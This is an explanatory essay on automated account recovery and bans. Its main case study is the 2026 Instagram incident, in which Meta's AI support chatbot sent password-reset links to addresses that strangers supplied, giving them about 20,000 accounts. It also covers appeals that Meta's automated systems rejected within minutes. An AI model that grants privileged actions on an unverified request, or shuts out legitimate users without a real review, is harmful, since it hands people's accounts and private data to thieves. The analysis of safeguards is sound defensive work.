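# Asymmetric automation: when machines grant access and machines deny appeals

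## Grants, refusals and the two kinds of mistake

In asymmetric automation, software grants accounts, payments or permissions without human review, and also rejects appeals from the people it has shut out. Social media platforms are the clearest example, though health insurers and border authorities automate parts of the same process. The arrangement is asymmetric because wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it harm different people, and only wrongful refusals reliably lead to complaints.

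### The terms

Suppose a woman called Ruth drops her phone into a lake. The phone held the app that produced her login codes, and she has forgotten the password to her photo-sharing account, so she asks the site to restore her access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for federal agencies, calls this account recovery. The authentication volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recognises four general methods: a recovery code Ruth saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a friend she named in advance, and a repeat of the identity check she went through when she joined.

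Resetting Ruth's password is a *grant*, a decision that gives someone what they asked for, such as access, money, treatment or permission. Turning her away is a *refusal*, a decision that withholds something or takes it away. Rejecting her appeal is also a refusal. A refusal doesn't have to follow a request, so removing her post or banning her from an account she has used for ten years counts too.

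Either decision can be wrong. When the site turns away the real Ruth, it makes a *false refusal*, because she was entitled to what she asked for. When it gives a stranger who claims to be Ruth access to her account, it makes a *false grant*. Both definitions assume that a right answer exists, and it does, since the person typing either is Ruth or isn't. But the site can't observe that answer directly and has to rely on evidence. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that an organisation that knew the right decision in every case would not need an algorithm to stand in for it. An organisation without that knowledge can still estimate its errors by examining a sample of cases more thoroughly or by checking later how old decisions turned out.

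Translating these mistakes into false positives and false negatives is risky because usage varies. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive when it benefits the person it concerns, so their false positive is a false grant. In fraud detection or passenger screening, a positive is usually an alarm, so a false positive is an innocent person the system has stopped.

An *appeal* is an affected person's request to have a decision reconsidered and changed. *Human review* is the examination of a decision by a person who has the information, time and authority to change it. An employee who sees only the software's decision on Ruth, or who has no button to reverse it, does not meet this definition. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes human involvement from human intervention.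 Involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision, and intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for a review. An older ICO post quotes European guidance that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

A decision is *solely automated* if no person had real influence on the outcome. The work of the engineers who built the system doesn't count as real influence. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, a law firm's summary, the regulator's reason is that design work ends before the system makes any real decision, so it cannot directly influence a particular outcome.

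The last term, *irreversible*, describes a decision whose main harm nobody can undo once the mistake is found, even if the decision itself is easy to reverse. If a site gives Ruth's account to a stranger, it can return the account to her in a minute, but it cannot make the stranger forget her private messages or recover the money he persuaded her friends to send. Refusals can be irreversible too. If Ruth sells pottery through the account and a mistaken ban lasts from November to January, lifting the ban will not bring back her Christmas sales.

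### Who decides what

Either a person or a machine can decide grants, and either can decide refusals and appeals, so there are four possible arrangements.

| Grants | Refusals and appeals | What happens when someone asks for Ruth's account |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | An employee handles every request, whichever way it goes. |
| Person | Machine | Software can turn the requester away and reject the appeal. Only an employee can let anyone in. |
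| **Machine** | **Machine** | **Asymmetric automation.** Software can let the requester in. It can also turn the requester away and reject the appeal. |
| Machine | Person | **The mirror image.** Software can let the requester in. Only an employee can turn anyone away. |

Hiring often follows the second row, with software rejecting most of the applications and a manager choosing among the rest. The reverse arrangement, in which software can grant a request but only a person can refuse it, is more humane for the person asking. But it doesn't protect an account owner when a stranger asks for access to the account, because if the software approves the request, no employee ever sees it.

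The rows describe rules, but practice can be harder to classify. In March, Meta (2026) wrote in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that people would continue to play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to more AI. Meta's statement would put its bans in the bottom row, but Constantin's report would put many of them in the row above.

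### A grant to one person can be a loss to another

Whether an account recovery system is permissive or strict depends on whose position one considers. People tend to call a system permissive if it grants requests easily and strict if it refuses them easily. A password reset grants access to whoever requested it. If that person is not the owner, the reset also takes the account away from the owner, who asked for nothing and may have been asleep at the time.

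A common argument for leniency does not account for Ruth's loss. Cofone and Strandburg argue that denying food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does society more harm than giving them to a family that does not, so they would accept an excess of false grants where a highly accurate test is too expensive. That seems right for food stamps, where the loss from a false grant is a modest sum spread over all taxpayers. Their reasoning does not apply to Ruth's account, where the whole loss from a false grant falls on her, though she had no part in the decision and gains nothing from the site's leniency toward others.

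The main volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires an organisation to list everyone whom a failure of its identity checks could hurt, including people who never use the service. NIST gives the example of an attacker who gets into a power plant's online controls and could harm people living nearby. The organisation first assesses the damage an impostor could do and picks a level of security to match. It then assesses the damage the security itself could do, such as to legitimate users who fail the check or give up halfway. NIST does not rank either kind of harm as greater in general.

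NIST does take a side on one narrower question. When someone reports a stolen password or security key, the service must decide whether to believe the report and cancel the credential. NIST judges that failing to cancel a stolen credential usually has worse consequences than cancelling a good one by mistake. This favours shutting off access when in doubt, which helps Ruth if a thief has her key but inconveniences her if the report came from someone who wanted to lock her out. NIST therefore tells services to judge how likely the report is to be genuine.

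### How each mistake comes to light

When the site turns Ruth away, she knows at once that this is a mistake, because she knows she is Ruth even though the site couldn't confirm it. She also has every reason to report it. A false grant is likely to go unreported, because the stranger has what he wanted and Ruth may not know that anyone made a request.

How long the account holder stays unaware of a false grant depends on small design choices. *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) examined what an attacker who can read a victim's email could do with different kinds of password recovery. Some sites emailed the existing password, so the attacker could share the account indefinitely without the owner noticing. Where recovery replaced the password, her old one would stop working, but she might well blame a fault in the website. NIST requires a notice to the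 account holder after every recovery, with instructions on what to do if she did not request it. The notice lets her report a false grant she might otherwise have missed, provided it reaches an address the attacker does not control.

Some systems have nobody to notify when they wrongly let someone through. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) examined public attitudes to the automated screening of air passengers. It left out terrorists and criminals whom the software fails to flag, on the grounds that they can be counted only in a controlled test where the researchers already know who is who. Outside a test, a miss may become known only through an attack.

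An organisation that judges its software by the complaints it receives will learn a good deal about false refusals and almost nothing about false grants. Strangers whom the site rightly turned away can complain just as owners do, so a raw count of failures or complaints overstates the false refusals. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* includes among its measures a failure rate adjusted for attempts that look fraudulent, and separate counts of confirmed, suspected and reported fraud. Complaints also miss some false refusals, because some people never complain. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that children, people with certain disabilities and people in financial difficulty may be less able to understand or challenge an automated decision. Someone who does not know the rules may also accept a wrong automated refusal as correct.

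In other settings, wrongful grants are the more visible mistake, at least to the people in charge. A lender sees every borrower who defaults, but it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and her claim that she would have proves nothing. Cofone and Strandburg observe that a cautious decision-maker whose overseers notice false grants more readily has a selfish reason to refuse too often. Expecting many complaints about refusals gives a decision-maker a selfish reason to grant too often. Either bias may be unrelated to which mistake does more harm.

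### What an appeal can repair

Ruth knows the refusal was a mistake, and an appeal lets her tell the site so that it can act. If the site accepts her appeal, she loses her account for a few days instead of perhaps permanently. An appeal can therefore make a mistake reversible, but only if the second review can reach a different decision from the first.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested language models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, where a person fails the standard route but qualifies through an exemption. In one scenario, about a 59-year-old veteran, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly answered "ineligible" on all three runs, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. GPT-5.4 got all of the benchmark's spacecraft scenarios right but 96.6% of a set about construction insurance in March 2026, a gap that later closed as the model changed. Newer models will presumably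 make fewer such errors. But if the same model decides both the application and the appeal from the same information, it is likely to repeat any error it makes, and the applicant will have used up her appeal.

False grants fit badly into this scheme. The stranger has no reason to appeal, and Ruth was never a party to the decision. Once she finds out, she has to start her own request, perhaps with an email address and phone number that no longer match the account because the stranger has changed them. The software may then reject her as an impostor, so one false grant can lead directly to a false refusal. This is part of why the Instagram takeovers of 2026, in which an AI assistant let strangers into other people's accounts, alarmed people who had never used the assistant.

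One remedy is to let the owner object before the grant takes effect. For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), researchers opened accounts protected by a second login step on 71 websites, then tried to recover them without it. Three sites imposed a waiting period and sent repeated warnings to the registered email address so that a real owner could stop a false request. Four restored access on the first message without further questions. On 30 sites, the researchers never regained access, although they were the rightful owners. A delay would give owners time to stop a stranger, but it would also make honest owners wait for access. That tradeoff is reasonable for a photo account but poor for someone who needs her bank account today.

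Appeals also need guarding, because an appeal against a refusal is itself a request for access. A thief who fails at the login page can try the recovery form, and if that fails, he can write to the complaints desk with a made-up story. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (2024) concludes that account recovery has to be as secure as the login it can bypass. NIST requires services to have human staff who can override the result when software settles a dispute, and to take steps against fraudsters who exploit the dispute process. A sympathetic employee with override powers is a safeguard for Ruth, but a fraudster could also persuade that employee to let him in.

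### Why companies automate both ends

Companies automate both grants and refusals because of volume, speed and cost. Meta says its support assistant typically responds in under five seconds at any hour, and that its newer enforcement systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the company previously covered about 80 languages. It says it applies its rules to billions of pieces of content, and it plans to rely less on the outside firms it pays for enforcement work. The ICO notes that automation also lets a start-up handle far more customers than it otherwise could and can make decisions more consistent, though errors spread just as quickly.

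Some of the benefit goes to users. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada rose by more than 30% in relative terms that year, with AI's help. That probably means fewer owners were locked out of their accounts. The figure alone cannot rule out that some of the extra recoveries went to the wrong people, because, as noted above, those people don't report it.

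A patient employee is not always a realistic alternative to the machine. In the 2023 recovery test, *We've Disabled MFA for You* counted six accounts that stayed lost because the researchers could not reach anyone at the website, in some cases because free accounts came with no support. A platform earns little from any one free account, and an employee's time costs the same whatever the account is worth. The company has to weigh harm to decide which mistakes would justify that expense, but it does not bear most of the harm itself. Ruth is harmed both when a stranger takes her account and when the site wrongly bans her.

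## Instagram account recovery, 2026: an AI assistant lets strangers in

In the spring of 2026, an automated recovery system run by Meta gave strangers control of thousands of Instagram accounts after they asked for password resets. Nothing in Meta's description of the incident suggests that an employee checked the requests first. The takeovers went on for about six weeks, and Meta discovered them on the day that instructions for the method began spreading on Telegram.

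### What Meta built

In December 2025 Meta was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook, and in March 2026 it brought the assistant to Instagram. The assistant could answer questions in both apps. On Facebook it could also reset a password, change privacy settings, edit a profile, report a scam, or show someone why a post had been removed and how to appeal. Meta wrote that the assistant would be able to take such actions on Instagram "in the future".

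In the March announcement, Meta also said it had started offering the assistant on both apps to people who could not log in, beginning with "select cases in the US and Canada". These people need help most, but they are also the hardest to tell apart from thieves because they can't log in to prove who they are.

Users who lost their accounts had long struggled to get help from Meta. According to Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, the company introduced the chatbot because these users had no human support. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, quoted a blog's estimate that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

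The tool that failed has several names. Meta's lawyers called it High Touch Support, internal documents mention an experiment called "IG Forgot Password Chat", and most news reports refer to the AI support assistant or the chatbot. These names probably all refer to one recovery chat for locked-out Instagram users. That would explain how strangers could reset Instagram passwords when the general assistant still could not. Meta has not made clear in its public statements how the tools are related.

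### From 17 April to 12 June

Meta reported that the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Hackers may have known of the flaw earlier. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed evidence from Telegram messages that it had existed for several months. Meta's date is probably more reliable for when the takeovers began, since only Meta has the records of who reset what.

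For most of that time the victims had little reason to suspect the recovery system. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, found that her password had changed without her knowledge. In a post that Tangermann quotes, she wondered whether a new Meta account page was "glitching out" or whether someone was trying to hack her.

Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, the hackers then posted pro-Iranian images and messages from the accounts of the Obama White House, which had been dormant since 2017, and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Other victims included the beauty retailer Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe. On Monday 1 June, the technology site 404 Media broke the story in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Reuters reported that the news sent Meta's shares down more than 5%.

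Meta's description of the repair changed over time. On 1 June its spokesman Andy Stone said the issue "has already been fixed". The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. On 5 June, in its *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta told state attorneys general that it had disabled the tool on the day of discovery and cancelled all outstanding reset links. It promised to fix the faulty check before switching the tool back on. A week later, Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that it had fixed the bug.

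Stone therefore most likely used "fixed" to mean that Meta had turned the tool off. The reports of 2 June may have come from owners who had only just noticed an earlier takeover, or the shutdown may have been incomplete, which outsiders cannot check.

### Why there are two totals

The Maine filing put the total at 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The copy of the letter sent to Nebraska gives 37 for that state and sets out three conditions for counting a user: someone had reset the password through the support tool, the account did not have two-factor authentication on, and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Meta called the count an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners.

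A few days later, Isaac and Tan (2026) reported a larger number in the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*. According to internal Meta documents, roughly 34,000 accounts were affected, and hackers breached 20,000 of those and changed the user names on more than 3,500.

So the two totals are consistent, and the filing covers the accounts that strangers probably entered. Neither Meta nor the Times explained what happened to the other 14,000 or so. Most likely, strangers obtained or used a reset link for those accounts but could not get in, often because the owner had two-factor authentication. Some later coverage did not distinguish between the two groups. For example, the headline of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes every affected account as exposed.

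Meta's caveat about real owners points to a difficulty with any repair. If Ruth had lost her old mailbox along with her phone and typed in a new address, the faulty system would have sent her a link too. It would have given the right person access, but only by luck, because it had no better evidence for her than for a thief.

### A reset link sent to the wrong address

A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user supplied differed from the one on the account. In its letter, Meta blames the failure of this check on "a bug in a separate code path." The system sent the link to the supplied address even when it didn't match, and whoever opened the link could choose a new password.

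Emailing a link tests identity only if the address was already on the account, because being able to read Ruth's mail is some evidence of being Ruth. If the requester supplies the address, opening the link shows only that they can read mail sent there.

Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, kept strangers out even after a reset. Meta wrote that a stranger could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published a video of the method also said it failed against accounts with a second factor. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* said instead that the attack bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. Meta and the hackers had no reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Reports of a bypass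 may have confused a code emailed during the reset with the separate code used for two-factor authentication.

The protection held because the reset changed the password but not the second factor. A recovery system that also switches off the second factor, as some of the 71 sites in the 2023 recovery test did, would need a stronger check.

### Was the chatbot at fault?

Meta's letter says the chatbot "worked properly and functioned as intended", and Stone told the Times that internal back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. By this account, the chatbot passed along requests that the back-end checks should have rejected. Meta would then only have to repair the check, look for the same bug in similar recovery systems, and bring the tool back, all of which it promised in June.

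Critics blamed Meta's earlier decision to give a chatbot such power. 404 Media said the takeovers showed "the extreme risk" of handing support or critical functions to AI. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model "was given privileged actions without privileged access controls". Experts who spoke to Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection, in which someone writes text that leads a language model to do what its operator did not intend. If they are right, fixing one check may not be enough, because another stranger will probably persuade the model with a better story. It would be safer to stop letting the model reset passwords.

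There is little evidence that the hackers had to persuade the model. 404 Media reports that they simply asked. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) also describes an attack that took almost no effort, and blames a rushed launch without basic testing. That criticism is hard to answer even if Meta is right about the code, because asking for a reset to an address that isn't on the account is one of the first things a tester would try.

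Borecraft's *Instagram’s AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers’ passwords* (2026), a post on a small technical blog, takes a position between the two. It recommends letting the model interpret a request and pass it on, while fixed checks "the model cannot override" decide whether the reset goes ahead. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance similarly told Reuters that the concern is less about the AI than about the safeguards on what it may do.

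This seems the most useful view, partly because it does not depend on who is right about the cause. The available explanation comes from Meta, which has the most to lose, and its letter covers the bug in only a few sentences. But ordinary code that compared two addresses would have stopped the takeovers whether the model was working properly or had been tricked. Removing the chatbot might not have stopped them, because a web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links.

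The critics have a stronger case about owners like Ruth who have lost access to the address on file. A strict check refuses all of them, so a company that wants to help them has to let a person or a machine weigh other evidence. A chatbot doing this could again be persuaded to let strangers in. An employee would be less of a risk, but fraudsters deceive human support staff too, as the threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security.

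Following its own reading of the incident, Meta decided to pause the one experiment and "leave all products on", with every other entry point still available, according to internal documents quoted by Isaac and Tan. That is a reasonable response to an isolated bug, but it is riskier if other recovery systems shared the fault. Meta's letter left that possibility open by promising a review of those systems.

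### What Meta could give back and what it couldn't

Wong told Reuters that reinstating her account took about five to ten minutes. Meta required the other affected users to pass a security checkpoint and prove their identity before anyone could use their accounts again. This cut off strangers who were still logged in.

MacRumors (2026) reported that some other victims could not get their accounts back through the AI and had no option to speak to a person. For them, a false refusal followed the false grant. Wong had inside knowledge of Meta and a public following, so her ten minutes may not be typical.

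A stranger who got in could have read private messages and seen the owner's email address, phone number, date of birth and linked accounts. Any such exposure can't be undone. Meta wrote that it did not know what information, if any, the intruders had viewed, so owners can't tell whether they need to worry. The intruders may also have read messages that other people had sent to the owners, but the total of 20,225 counts only account holders.

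The hackers also targeted account names. Short names and common words fetch high prices, and the hackers claimed to have seized names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. The Decoder reported that some changed hands within minutes and that sellers offered them on Telegram. Meta controls the names on its service, so it could in principle take one back from a buyer, but it did not mention doing so in its letter. Even if it did take a name back, the thief would keep the money, and anyone who had trusted messages sent under the name in the meantime would already have been misled.

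Meta was slow to notify users compared with the speed of the thefts. It dated its notice 12 June, and the Maine listing gives 19 June as the date it informed them. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) mentioned reports that Instagram had begun sending password reset notifications in the first week of June. Even then, an owner whose account was stolen on 17 April could have waited about seven weeks for any warning. According to the Maine listing, Meta did not offer victims identity-theft protection.

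### Safeguards that need no human reviewer

Several automatic safeguards could have stopped or limited these takeovers without an employee reading each request.

| Safeguard | Effect on takeovers like these | Cost to a real owner |
|---|---|---|
| Send links only to an address already on the account | Stops them, unless the thief can also read the owner's mail | Shuts out an owner who has lost that mailbox |
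| Keep the second factor in force after a reset | Stops the stranger at login, as it did in 2026 | An owner who has lost the phone needs another way in |
| Warn the old address and phone number | Tells the owner, but may come too late to prevent the first login | Almost none |
| Wait before a change takes effect, and let the owner cancel it | Gives an attentive owner time to object | Hours or days without the account |
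| Check for a familiar device or ask for a selfie video | Adds evidence that a stranger may find hard to supply | May fail an owner with a new phone, or a business account with no face to match |

The address check should come first because it doesn't inconvenience most owners. A warning and a waiting period are more useful for the owners the check would shut out. If Ruth asks for a link to her old address, the site can send it at once. If she asks for a new address, the site can send a warning to the old one, wait a few days and proceed only if nobody objects. Most people would never have to wait. The scheme works less well for an account like the Obama White House's, where there may be nobody reading the warnings.

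A warning alone offers weak protection. Reuters reported that Wong had received several reset requests but still lost her account. An alert helps most when the owner can still refuse the change.

Meta already had some of these tools. Its December 2025 announcement promised better text and email alerts about risky activity, improved recognition of familiar devices, and an optional selfie video for people recovering an account. In March, Meta described an AI system that had stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits on the same account. It is unclear whether the recovery chat used any of these protections, but if it did, they failed in thousands of cases.

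A daily count of links sent to addresses that were not on the account could also have revealed the bug in April. According to Meta, the system should have rejected every request for such a link, so the count should have been zero. The 20,225 accounts average about 450 a day over the six weeks, though the true pace was probably uneven. Someone would have had to check the count, but nobody would have had to review individual requests.

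Stone cited the previous year's 30% rise in account recoveries when he defended the company's automated support to the Times. Such a measure could have counted each stranger's reset as a success.

### Lawsuits, regulators and the assistant today

Stone said in June that Meta was notifying regulators. By early December 2026 there was no prominent report of a regulator's penalty or a court ruling over the takeovers, although investigations can continue for a long time without publicity.

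Instagram users who sue Meta for breach of contract might have to identify a promise the company broke. In an earlier case, Facebook users said Meta had failed to protect their accounts from hackers. William Orrick, a federal judge in California, dismissed their claims in January 2026 because they had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). He allowed them to try again, and by the end of June Meta was asking the court to dismiss the new version, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026). Instagram users would have stronger facts, because Meta has admitted that its own system sent the links.

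After the takeovers, Meta's product page for the assistant still listed password resets and help regaining account access as features available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram". It is unclear whether Meta has restored the Instagram recovery chat it paused in June.

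## Meta account bans: AI decides and AI hears the appeal

Meta uses software to ban Facebook and Instagram accounts, and many banned users believe that software also rejects their appeals. But according to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a page on Meta's transparency site, teams of human experts make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". Some users' experiences are hard to reconcile with that, though banned users can't see who or what rejected their appeals.

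### From detection to deletion

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. The ruling describes Meta's rules in some detail but gives incomplete information about who applies them.

| Step | What happens | Does a person take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or another user flags a post or an account | Sometimes. Meta uses both software and reviewers |
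| Penalty | The account collects strikes, or Meta bans it for one "egregious" violation | In cases that employees escalate. Bans for too many strikes are automatic |
| Notice | Meta tells the user about the ban, often without naming a post | Not public |
| Appeal | The user asks Meta to look again | Meta says people make the final decision, but some users get a rejection within minutes |
| Deletion | Meta erases the account and its contents | Not public |

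A strike is a mark against an account for breaking a rule. Meta doesn't issue one for every violation, and strikes expire after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and later ones bring restrictions. Meta disables an account that reaches the limit for ordinary strikes or the separate limit for severe ones.

On Facebook, the restrictions include suspensions of increasing length. On Instagram, Meta only stops the user from broadcasting live, a feature open to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. An Instagram user who never broadcasts could therefore lose the account after a penalty that had no practical effect. The rules are also hard to look up. The Board found that Meta listed a 30-day restriction at five strikes on one page and at ten on another.

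Egregious violations bypass the strikes. They include child sexual exploitation, serious threats of violence and some dealing in high-risk drugs. Meta told the Board that it assesses these cases individually, which suggests that a person reviews them, and internal experts did review the case before the Board. But when Meta banned the event organiser Athenia Rodney over alleged child exploitation in 2025, it told her that its technology had found the violation and acted on it. Her notice appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation.

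Deletion could make a mistaken ban irreversible. One user wrote in the Garland Journal that Meta gave 30 days' notice of deletion. Meta evidently keeps some accounts for longer, because Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, got back his photos, messages and followers after months offline. A longer delay before deletion would give Meta more time to correct its mistakes, but it would also mean storing the data of people who want it deleted.

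### Who decides the appeal?

In March 2026, Meta promised that people would make the final decision. Constantin reports that months later it laid off thousands of employees, including some who judged accounts and appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals and better explanations of bans.

The promise and the complaints could both be accurate. Software might reject most appeals and pass only a few to a person for a final decision. Or a reviewer might see every appeal with the software's recommendation and approve that recommendation in seconds. To tell which is happening, an outsider would need to know how many appeals Meta receives, what share a person reads, and how long each review takes. Meta's page on AI enforcement gives none of these figures.

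Human reviewers can also make mistakes. According to a 2025 BBC report quoted by Slashdot, a human moderator apparently double-checked and upheld a man's Instagram ban in June. Instagram restored his account at the end of July, apologised, and told him he had done nothing wrong.

### Camille Hanson's English lessons

Camille Hanson and her husband Calvin run a business from Portugal that teaches English to non-native speakers. They had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. According to *Instagram*, a report on the case by the technology site Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post was the problem.

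Hanson pressed the appeal button. A week later Meta rejected her appeal and said it would permanently delete all her information. "You cannot request another review of this decision," Meta wrote. Calvin compared it to someone shutting down a physical shop overnight.

Constantin calls this appeal automated. It may have been, but a week is also long enough for a person to have handled it, and the reported wording of the rejection doesn't show which happened. The difference has some legal importance because the Hansons live in the EU, where platforms must involve staff in appeals.

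The New York Times then asked Meta about the Hansons' accounts and four others. Meta investigated, restored the Hansons' accounts and apologised. It wrote to Camille that her activity did follow the rules on fraud and deception. Nothing suggests that she had supplied new evidence since her first appeal. Most likely Meta already had what it needed to clear her then, and either nobody looked at it or somebody misjudged it.

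A few weeks after restoring Suarez's account, Meta suspended it again for alleged copyright violations, which he denied. Meta restored the account a second time shortly after the Times asked about it.

### Jasmine Ault's twenty years of memories

Jasmine Ault of Toronto got her answer much faster. According to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026), Meta shut down her 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, one of them for her dog, on 24 September 2026.

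The fullest account of her appeal is in SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on CBC News. Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of submitting it, she learned that Meta had closed her case and would not let her appeal again. Meta's only explanation for banning the Facebook account was that it "doesn't follow our rules".

She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes account support, because she thought it would let her talk to a human. She was connected to another chatbot, which closed her ticket on the grounds that she had reached her limit of support interactions.

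Software probably decided this appeal. A human reviewer can judge a single post in a minute or two, but would have had to be free as soon as Ault pressed the button, and could hardly have examined 20 years of material. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* also attributes the closure to Meta's AI, but Meta has not confirmed it. When The Canadian Press sent questions, Meta pointed to a blog post about its support tools.

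It is less certain that the ban was a false refusal, because Meta hasn't publicly said which rule it thinks Ault broke. She suspects a hacker. She found a record of suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. Without a reason for the ban, she couldn't know whether her appeal needed to prove that someone else had used her account or explain an old photograph that the software might have misread.

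Meanwhile, Ault could not tell her friends that she hadn't blocked them. She works in marketing and communications and had used the accounts to attract consulting clients, who could no longer see her portfolio.

### Athenia Rodney, hacked and then banned

Athenia Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, which commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. When Meta banned her in 2025, she lost six personal and work accounts. She searched the group's photo archive for anything that might have set off the software and found nothing. Then she remembered that Meta had warned her shortly before the ban about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore, though she lives in Atlanta.

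Meta later concluded that hackers had taken over the JuneteenthNY account and broken its rules on child safety. Meta's systems had wrongly let the hackers in, and Meta then wrongly refused to give the account back to Rodney because of what they had done. She changed her passwords, sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times asked about her.

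Meta maintains that the original ban was correct, and as an emergency measure it was. Leaving the account with hackers who were using it to break child safety rules would have been worse for everyone, including Rodney. But her appeal required Meta to decide separately whether the person now asking for the account was its owner and had nothing to do with the posts. Meta's own login warnings were evidence on that point.

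An appeals process could check for such warnings automatically. If it found one, it could keep the account offline while a person worked out who had posted the material. Real offenders would learn to fake a hack, for example by logging in through a server abroad, so a warning should lead to a closer look rather than automatic reinstatement.

Rodney lost her photos and also some credibility with sponsors, who used to check the group's pages to confirm that it was genuine. After the ban they found an account with about 500 followers and doubted that the organisation had existed for 17 years.

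Thieves may trigger bans on purpose. ClickOnDetroit's *Hacked, robbed, then banned* (2026) describes Jason Keilman, who owns a hearing aid business in Michigan. Hackers got into his account twice and stole $950 through his advertising account. Meta then banned him permanently over a false accusation of child sexual exploitation, and the station reports that the hackers probably triggered the ban to stop him from recovering the account. Keilman paid for Meta Verified and appealed several times without success.

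### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised.

If both percentages describe the same set of cases, the new tools are a real improvement. A reviewer can usually catch more violations by being stricter, but this also causes more false refusals. Improving both measures requires telling guilty and innocent users apart more accurately.

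However, it is unclear what Meta measured. The figures could come from posts, where the user loses one photo to a mistake, or from bans, where the user loses the whole account. They could describe first decisions or appeals. The sample matters too, because most posts are easy to judge, and a tool could do well on them while failing on unusual accounts. Meta's results also seem to vary widely by subject. In March, Meta reported that its AI made over 60% fewer mistakes than before in early tests on adult sexual solicitation.

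A lower error rate may not reduce the number of wronged users if the new tools act against more people. Suppose human reviewers take action against 1,000 users and 100 of those actions are mistakes. With a 13% lower error rate, the tools would make 87 mistakes per 1,000 actions. If they also acted against 15% more users, they would make about 100 mistakes in total.

The 13% also depends on what counts as a mistake. Before deploying an AI system, Meta compares its decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. If the 13% comes from a similar comparison, a mistake means a disagreement with Meta's own experts. That is a sensible way to check whether an image breaks a rule on nudity, but a poor way to check whether a hacker posted it, unless the experts can see the login records. Since Meta regards the ban on Rodney's hacked account as correct, her case might not count as a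 mistake.

Meta's other published error rates use different denominators. In January 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten content removals may have been mistakes. More recently Meta has reported that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. SmarterArticles cites both figures, which could both be true even if Meta's accuracy did not improve in between. If users post a billion items and Meta removes five million, 10% of them wrongly, it makes 500,000 mistakes, or 0.05% of everything posted. Neither figure measures the share of account bans that were mistakes.

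Roberts has a fair point about older tools, because the five cases can't show that the new tools are bad. By Meta's count, two of the five bans were mistakes, two followed hacks and one was justified, but a newspaper picked the accounts, so these numbers don't give an error rate for the old tools either. But Hanson objected to the rejection of her appeal as well as to the ban, and Roberts's reported remarks don't cover who or what rejected it.

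### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a ban

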